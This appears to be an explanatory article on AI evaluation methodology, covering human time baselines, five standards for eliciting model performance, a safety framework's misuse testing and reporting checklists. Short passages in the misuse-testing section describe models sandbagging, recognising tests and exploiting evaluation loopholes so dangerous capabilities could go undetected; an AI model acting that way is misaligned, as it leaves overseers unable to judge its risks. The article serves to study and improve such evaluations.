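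The formula depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $t$. If every person had taken twice as long, every model's horizon would double, but the order of the models and the rate of progress would stay the same. Errors that affect only some tasks can distort both.

Familiarity with the work greatly affects how long people take to do it. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A job that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. A horizon of five hours in contractor time is relevant to a company considering a model for work that a newcomer would do, but it would exaggerate how much of an experienced employee's day the model could replace.

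Incentives can also change the scale. People paid by the hour may work slowly, while those paid a bonus for speed may skip checks. If people are paid even when they give up, fewer will finish the hardest tasks, and those who do may be unusually skilled.

METR's usual estimate of a task's length leaves out failed attempts, which can make the task seem shorter than it is. Suppose the four finishers in the earlier example took 10, 12, 20 and 40 hours, a geometric mean of 17.6 hours. If the other six worked for 20 hours without finishing, then eight of the ten people would have needed more than 17.6 hours, assuming they could do the task at all. The official length would then be less than a typical participant needs, so a model that completed the task would get too little credit. If people fail most often on long tasks, this would lower the measured time horizons of the strongest models and make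 progress look slower. But if the six lacked the necessary expertise, leaving them out would be right.

The horizon also doesn't measure how reliable models are compared with people. The human times come only from successful attempts, so a model that completes half of all four-hour tasks isn't necessarily much less dependable than a professional. To compare their reliability, an evaluator would also need to know how often people completed those tasks.

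### Which conditions can match

Evaluators can score people and models by the same rule, but they can't match everything else, such as cost. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize adds that the fee mostly pays for a person's time, and that electricity equivalent to the brain's energy use would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The model therefore cost about 27 times as much as a person if the human cost is the fee, or about 500,000 times as much if it is the energy.

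Ten runs of a model aren't exactly equivalent to ten people each making one attempt, because the runs all use the same weights while the people differ in knowledge and habits. The spread among the runs shows how consistent the model is, but it can't be compared directly with the spread among people.

| Condition | What an evaluator can do | What can't match |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Recruit people who suit the claim and describe them | One model has no equivalent of a varied population |
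| Instructions | State the same goal, rules and scoring rule, and explain each side's controls | A model may recognise the test from its training |
| Practice | Give both the same examples or practice task | A person's earlier life and a model's training |
| Interface | Use a form that suits each side, and try more than one | No single form is equally easy for both |
| Memory | Let the model keep its reasoning, and let people take notes | People can't forget each thought on request |
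| Tools | Allow both to run programs, or neither | Ability to use the tools, unless that is part of the test |
| Time and budget | Set limits that rarely stop either side, and report the costs | Hours of human work and tokens have no common unit |
| Incentives | Tell both what earns credit | Pay and boredom affect people but have no clear equivalent for a model |
| Fatigue | Keep sessions short and vary the order of the tasks | A model can start every task afresh |
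| Giving up | Count all attempts on both sides, and report finishers separately | Nobody knows whether a person who stopped would have succeeded |

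## Ways to standardise elicitation effort

Evaluators who compare models must decide how much work to put into each one's setup. They can run every model in one common setup, tune a setup for each model with equal effort, use the best setup anyone has found, test the product that customers buy, or match the effort that a feared misuser could put in. These five standards measure different things and can lead to different conclusions about the same two models.

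### One pair of models, five verdicts

Suppose Models A and B each attempt 100 tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. A security company might buy either model to test its clients' defences, and a criminal might use either to attack those clients. The figures in the table are invented and represent exact success rates, so none of the differences between them are due to chance.

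| Standard | Question it answers | Model A | Model B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common setup | Ranking: which model does better in this particular agent? | 50% | 42% | A leads by 8 points |
| Equal tuning | Ranking: which does better after the same amount of work? | 55% | 55% | Level |
| Best setup found | Forecasting: what might ordinary users soon be able to do? | 70% | 84% | B leads by 14 points |
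| Product | Buying: which is worth the money? | 60% | 64% | B solves 4 more tasks, but A costs a quarter as much |
| Matched misuse | Ruling out danger: what could a criminal do with it? | 62% | 50% | A needs stronger safeguards, B doesn't |

Model B relies on private reasoning that carries over from one step to the next, and the common scaffold discards it. Forty hours of tuning recover part of the lost performance by getting B to write better notes. The best setup known keeps the reasoning and lets B work for much longer.

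B is also expensive. Its developer's own agent costs $20 per task to run, while A's costs $5. The imagined criminal can spend $10 per task, which is twice the usual cost for A but only half the usual cost for B. The evaluator decided in advance that a model would need stronger safeguards if the criminal could reach a 60% success rate with it. A therefore needs them and B doesn't, even though B scores far higher in the best setup.

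### Which components belong to the candidate

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, trace many such disagreements to an unstated choice about what the test compares, which they call the candidate. If the candidate is a language model, the evaluator keeps the prompt, scaffold, memory, tools and budget the same for every model. If the candidate is a complete agent, most of those components are part of the agent and may differ, while the evaluator fixes the tasks, environment, scorer and resource limits.

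The same distinction applies in motor racing. Engineers can compare two engines on a test bench under the same load. But a lap time also depends on the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy, so a faster lap doesn't prove that the car has a better engine.

Zhu and colleagues give every component one of three roles: the evaluator fixes it, it belongs to the candidate, or the evaluator deliberately varies it to check whether the result holds. Any other difference between two runs confounds the comparison. If candidate A's scaffold keeps its reasoning and candidate B's doesn't, that is a legitimate advantage for A in a test of complete agents, but a flaw in the experiment in a test of models. An evaluator can change a model's prompt to test its robustness, but changing a complete agent's prompt produces a different agent.

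They recommend that leaderboards rank models and complete agents separately. In the invented example, A would lead the model ranking and B the agent ranking, and both rankings would be right. ARC Prize's plan to publish results from two harnesses is a step in this direction.

Even after deciding who owns each component, someone has to set a standard for how much effort should go into improving it. One evaluator could spend an afternoon building a complete agent around Model B and another could spend a year, and both would be testing complete agents.

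### One setup for every model

When evaluators run every model in the same setup, they can attribute a difference in scores to the models, at least within that setup. For a long time, however, readers had little choice but to compare scores from different scaffolds. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project selected nine models and nine benchmarks in web navigation, programming, science and customer service. Earlier evaluations had run four or more of those models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

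The project filled this gap with 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. Its software connects any scaffold to any of the benchmarks, records the cost, and runs hundreds of machines in parallel. Previously, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. For most benchmarks, the project used an existing scaffold made for that kind of task, and on three it also used a general-purpose one. The setup was therefore the same for every model on a given benchmark, but not across all benchmarks.

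The main objection is that giving every model the same prompt can be unfair. AssistantBench, one of the nine benchmarks, instructs agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed this instruction so strictly that they withheld correct answers in which they had low confidence, so it lowered their scores more than those of other models.

Settings that look the same can differ. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs, high reasoning effort meant 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, whereas OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens its levels allow. The project also found that some providers replaced a model's weights without changing its name or telling users. A fault in a shared setup can affect every model at once. One customer-service scaffold leaked test data, and the researchers discovered this only after paying for many of the runs, which they had to exclude.

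Zhu and colleagues reply that a common setup doesn't have to be neutral, provided that the evaluator describes it and limits the claim to it. "A beat B in this scaffold" remains true even if the scaffold suits A. This defence is sound, but readers tend to forget the condition. They are less likely to be misled if the evaluator runs several common setups. If A led in five scaffolds with different memory and tools, it would be hard to attribute the lead to the scaffold. In the invented example, a second scaffold that kept the reasoning might well have put B ahead.

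Zhu and colleagues warn against using one company's product as the common scaffold, because scores for other companies' models would then partly measure how well those models fit a scaffold built around a different model.

A common setup also has to change over time, as developers fix bugs and providers alter their interfaces. Zhu and colleagues suggest running a few of the same models in both the old version and the new one. Suppose an update raises Model A from 50% to 53% and Model B from 42% to 51%, and a new Model C scores 52% on the updated version. A leaderboard that mixed the versions would show C beating A by 2 points, although A leads by 1 on the current version. Since B's score rose three times as much as A's, no single correction would make the old scores comparable, and the leaderboard should start a new series of scores.

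### The same tuning effort for each model

An evaluator who develops a scaffold while testing Model A, then runs Model B in it, has tuned the scaffold only for A. Tuning equally for both models removes A's advantage. It also resembles how a software company would use either model, since the company would adapt its prompts and tools to whichever one it picked. In the invented example, 40 hours of tuning add 5 points to A's score and 13 to B's, which eliminates A's lead.

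But equal effort doesn't leave the models equally well elicited. After the 40 hours, A is 15 points below its best known score and B is 29 points below. The result also depends on how long the elicitation continues. Suppose the evaluator had measured both models at several points during the 40 hours.

| Hours of tuning per model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% |
| 10 | 54% | 46% |
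| 20 | 55% | 51% |
| 40 | 55% | 55% |

A company that can spare 20 hours should choose A, but one that can spare several months should probably choose B, because B keeps improving after A has stopped. Reporting the whole series answers much of the objection, just as a success curve does for inference budgets. The evaluator could also keep working on each model until another ten hours adds less than a point to its score. The model that is harder to elicit would then get more of the evaluator's time, which suits a study of what the models can do but not a study of which one gains more from a fixed amount of work.

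An evaluator who doesn't trust hours as a unit of effort can give each model the same automated search instead. The International Network's protocol requires a log of every change, which also makes unequal effort easier to detect. If the log contains 60 changes for model A and 4 for model B, readers can see that the comparison favours model A.

Zhu and colleagues hold that separately optimising each model's planning strategy produces a comparison of agents, so they would not count this result as a comparison of models. This is right in that the 55% reflects both Model B and its tuned setup. However, if the same procedure produced both setups, the comparison is still informative about the models, because it shows how much that procedure can get out of each.

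### The best setup anyone can find

Prompts and scaffolds are easy to copy. Once one person publishes a setup in which Model B solves 84% of the tasks, others can use it without repeating the work. The best score available today may therefore be a good forecast of ordinary performance in a year. Someone who planned for the future using B's 42% would expect far too little of the model. The best available score is also the closest of the five standards to capability.

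Under this standard, a model's score depends on how much attention it has received as well as on its ability. If thousands of people have spent a year improving setups for B, and A came out last week, B's 14-point lead may come entirely from their work. The record can only rise, so older models benefit from having been available for longer. The standard also favours setups that overfit the benchmark or scored well by luck.

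An evaluator can reduce these problems by retesting the winning setups on new tasks and trying each model in the other's best setup. If A scored 76% in the setup built for B, its best score would rise from 70% to 76%, and B's lead would fall to 8 points. The evaluator should also report when each record was set and how long each model has been available. These steps don't ensure that the models receive equal attention, but forecasters may not need that. A record score that holds up on retesting is informative about what models will be able to do, even if nobody can tell whether the next improvement will come from the model or the scaffold.

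Forecasters can also use a common setup, as Pimpale and colleagues did. Testing models with the same simple scaffold for years shows how fast they improve, while testing them with the best setups shows the level people can reach.

### The product as customers use it

A customer gets the model, scaffold, memory and tools in one package, so there is little reason to separate them in the test. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a provider's filter that blocks a request before it reaches the model. A researcher measuring the model should record this separately from a wrong answer, but for a customer who needed the task done, a blocked request is a failure whichever component caused it.

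The customer also pays for every attempt. In the invented example, A's product solves 60 tasks for $500 and B's solves 64 for $2,000, or about $8 per solved task for A and $31 for B. B's four extra solved tasks cost $1,500 more, or $375 each, so B is worth buying only if each extra solved task is worth more than $375 to the customer. If the customer can tell which attempts failed, it could also rerun A on its 40 failures for $200, and A would overtake B by solving five of them.

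In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs on ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 and o4-mini both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. A ranking by accuracy alone would not show this difference in cost.

Providers often change their products, and may alter the prompt, memory or model without announcing it. A score from March may not describe the product a customer gets in June, and the customer can't tell from a change in the score which component caused it. Customers don't need to know the cause, but they do need a recent result. They can keep a small set of their own tasks, rerun it whenever they renew a contract, and treat a changed product as a new candidate. The tasks should resemble their actual work, including the vague requests that their staff write.

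### Effort matched to a feared misuser

A developer that wants to rule out danger needs to know what particular people could do with the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. Its evaluations are meant to approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could extract. The testers use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. They also consider how much access the adversary would have. For example, if OpenAI planned to publish the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could.

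In practice, this clause comes close to requiring the best setup anyone can find. One of the framework's thresholds is whether a model could help novices with a basic technical background make known biological or chemical weapons. Even tests for this threshold need the best published scaffolds, since novices can copy them. The adversary's limits mainly affect other parts of the test, such as the amount of computation, access to the weights, and the skill of the person writing the prompts.

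OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the capability that may emerge in real use, and says it will reassess its evaluations as techniques improve. It lists two possible responses to sandbagging. Testers can use an elicitation method that overcomes it, or make a conservative upper estimate of how the model would have scored without it. The second response doesn't require testers to find the hidden ability, but they still need some basis for the estimate, such as the trend in earlier models' scores.

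In September 2026, OpenAI applied the framework in *Path to Astra* and judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold for critical cybersecurity capability. This means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Because the finding is about what the model can do with tools, a test without them could not have shown that it was below the threshold.

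OpenAI may soon change these rules. The current version dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The weakness of matched misuse is that somebody has to guess what the misuser can afford, and a low guess makes a dangerous model look safe. In the invented example, B scores 50%, below the 60% line, when the criminal has $10 per task. If the price of running B halved, the same $10 would pay for a run as long as the product's, and the score might approach 64%. The price change alone could therefore make the finding that B doesn't need stronger safeguards out of date.

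The evaluator can allow for this by testing with a larger budget than the criminal is likely to have. Testing B with $40 per task would show whether it crosses the line after a fourfold fall in price. This margin may lead a company to restrict a model that nobody could have misused, but that risk is reasonable to accept when the harm is severe. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

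Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, a larger elicitation budget may only produce more of the same behaviour.

### When an elicitation clause has legal force

Laws in two jurisdictions now refer to company safety frameworks, which makes the wording of those frameworks more important. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes both laws. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish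 their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework.

A promise to use the best available scaffolds could therefore have legal consequences, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that a company had broken it without knowing which scaffolds existed at the time, which ones the company tried and how well each performed. Stelling and colleagues found similar difficulties in many kinds of commitment. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, partly because many commitments were too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. These scores measure the written commitments, not what the companies do, and they cover much more than elicitation.

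A company could make its clause easier to check by naming the adversary, the budget, the scaffolds it considered and the events that would trigger a new test. For example, outsiders can verify a promise to retest when the price falls by half, but not a promise to retest "as needed".

### What published papers disclose

A good standard does little for readers if the evaluator doesn't describe the setup. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how often academic papers describe theirs. They used a language model to identify 18,574 papers, mostly published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They were able to check the full text of about a quarter.

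| Information | Share of full texts that give it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that have it | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies to the model | 1.2% |

The figure for reasoning comes from only 524 papers, since most of the others tested models without that option. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, so reporting has improved but is still poor. It also varies by field, with about 28% of medical papers giving the evaluation date, compared with 5% of programming papers. Most of these studies don't test agents, so agent benchmarks may be better or worse documented.

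When a paper leaves out a detail about elicitation, a reader can't tell whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the researchers left its reasoning off. The omission doesn't show that they put little work into elicitation, since they may have given the model tools and a good prompt without describing them.

The number Gringras and Salahshoor report for their main concept, the "publication elicitation gap", mostly measures how outdated the tested models are. For each paper, they subtract the rating of the best model tested from the rating of the best model available when the researchers ran the test. The ratings come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

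This calculation doesn't include the prompt, scaffold or budget, so two papers that tested GPT-4o in the same month would have the same gap even if one used an excellent scaffold and the other a careless prompt. The gap compares two models, whereas an elicitation gap usually compares one model's scores in two setups. Gringras and Salahshoor track undisclosed settings separately from the gap.

The size of the gap is also uncertain, mainly because so few papers say when testing took place. When a paper didn't, the researchers generally assumed a delay of 180 days between testing and publication. Assuming no delay raised the median to 14.84, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a rated model, the median was only 3.52, though papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways.

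Gringras and Salahshoor also try to illustrate how poor settings add up. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning, tools or a good scaffold, which together lower the score to 9.9%. The drop doesn't measure how much elicitation contributes, because the three downgrades with measured results also switch to an older model, and the other six are estimates from related comparisons.

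### A minimal reporting list

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that covers the exact model version, evaluation date, reasoning, tools, scaffolding, prompting and sampling settings. Zhu and colleagues add the evaluation's target, the role of each component, the benchmark and scorer versions, the budget, the retry policy and the uncertainty. Neither list covers tuning effort in much detail. The following table combines the essential items from both lists, adds tuning effort, and gives an error that reporting each item would prevent.

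| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The standard of effort and the question the score should answer | Reading a score from a common setup as a forecast of what the model could do |
| The exact model version, the provider and the test date | Treating two different models with the same name as one |
| Reasoning effort and temperature, with a check that they took effect | Attributing to the model a low score that came from a setting |
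| The full system prompt and an example of a task statement | Crediting the model with a diagnosis or method that the prompt supplied |
| The scaffold's version, its tools and what it keeps in memory | Mistaking lost memory for an inability to learn |
| Limits on tokens, time, steps and money, and how many runs reached them | Counting unfinished runs as wrong answers |
| Attempts per task, feedback, and the rule for choosing an answer | Comparing the best of ten attempts with a single attempt |
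| The scoring rule, including how it treats cheating and faulty tasks | Reading successful exploits as successful work |
| Tuning for each model: hours, setups tried, computation and tasks used | Mistaking more careful tuning, or a lucky prompt, for a better model |
| The task set, the number of tasks and the uncertainty | Comparing scores from different tasks, or treating noise as a lead |
| For a human baseline, who took part and under what conditions | Calling a model superhuman because the people had little time or practice |

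An evaluator can fit most of this into a paragraph and a link to the logs. For Model B's 42%, they might write that they wanted to rank models in one simple scaffold and tested the 3 March version through the developer's own service on 10 March, at high reasoning effort. The scaffold offered a command line and discarded private reasoning after each step. The model had one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, without feedback and with a limit of 2 million tokens, which 31 runs reached. The evaluator had developed the prompt on 20 other tasks using only Model A. A real score of 42% from such a test would have a 95% interval of about 32% to 52%.

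A reader of that paragraph could see three reasons to doubt that B is the weaker model: the scaffold discarded its reasoning, nearly a third of its runs stopped at the limit, and all the tuning was done for its competitor.
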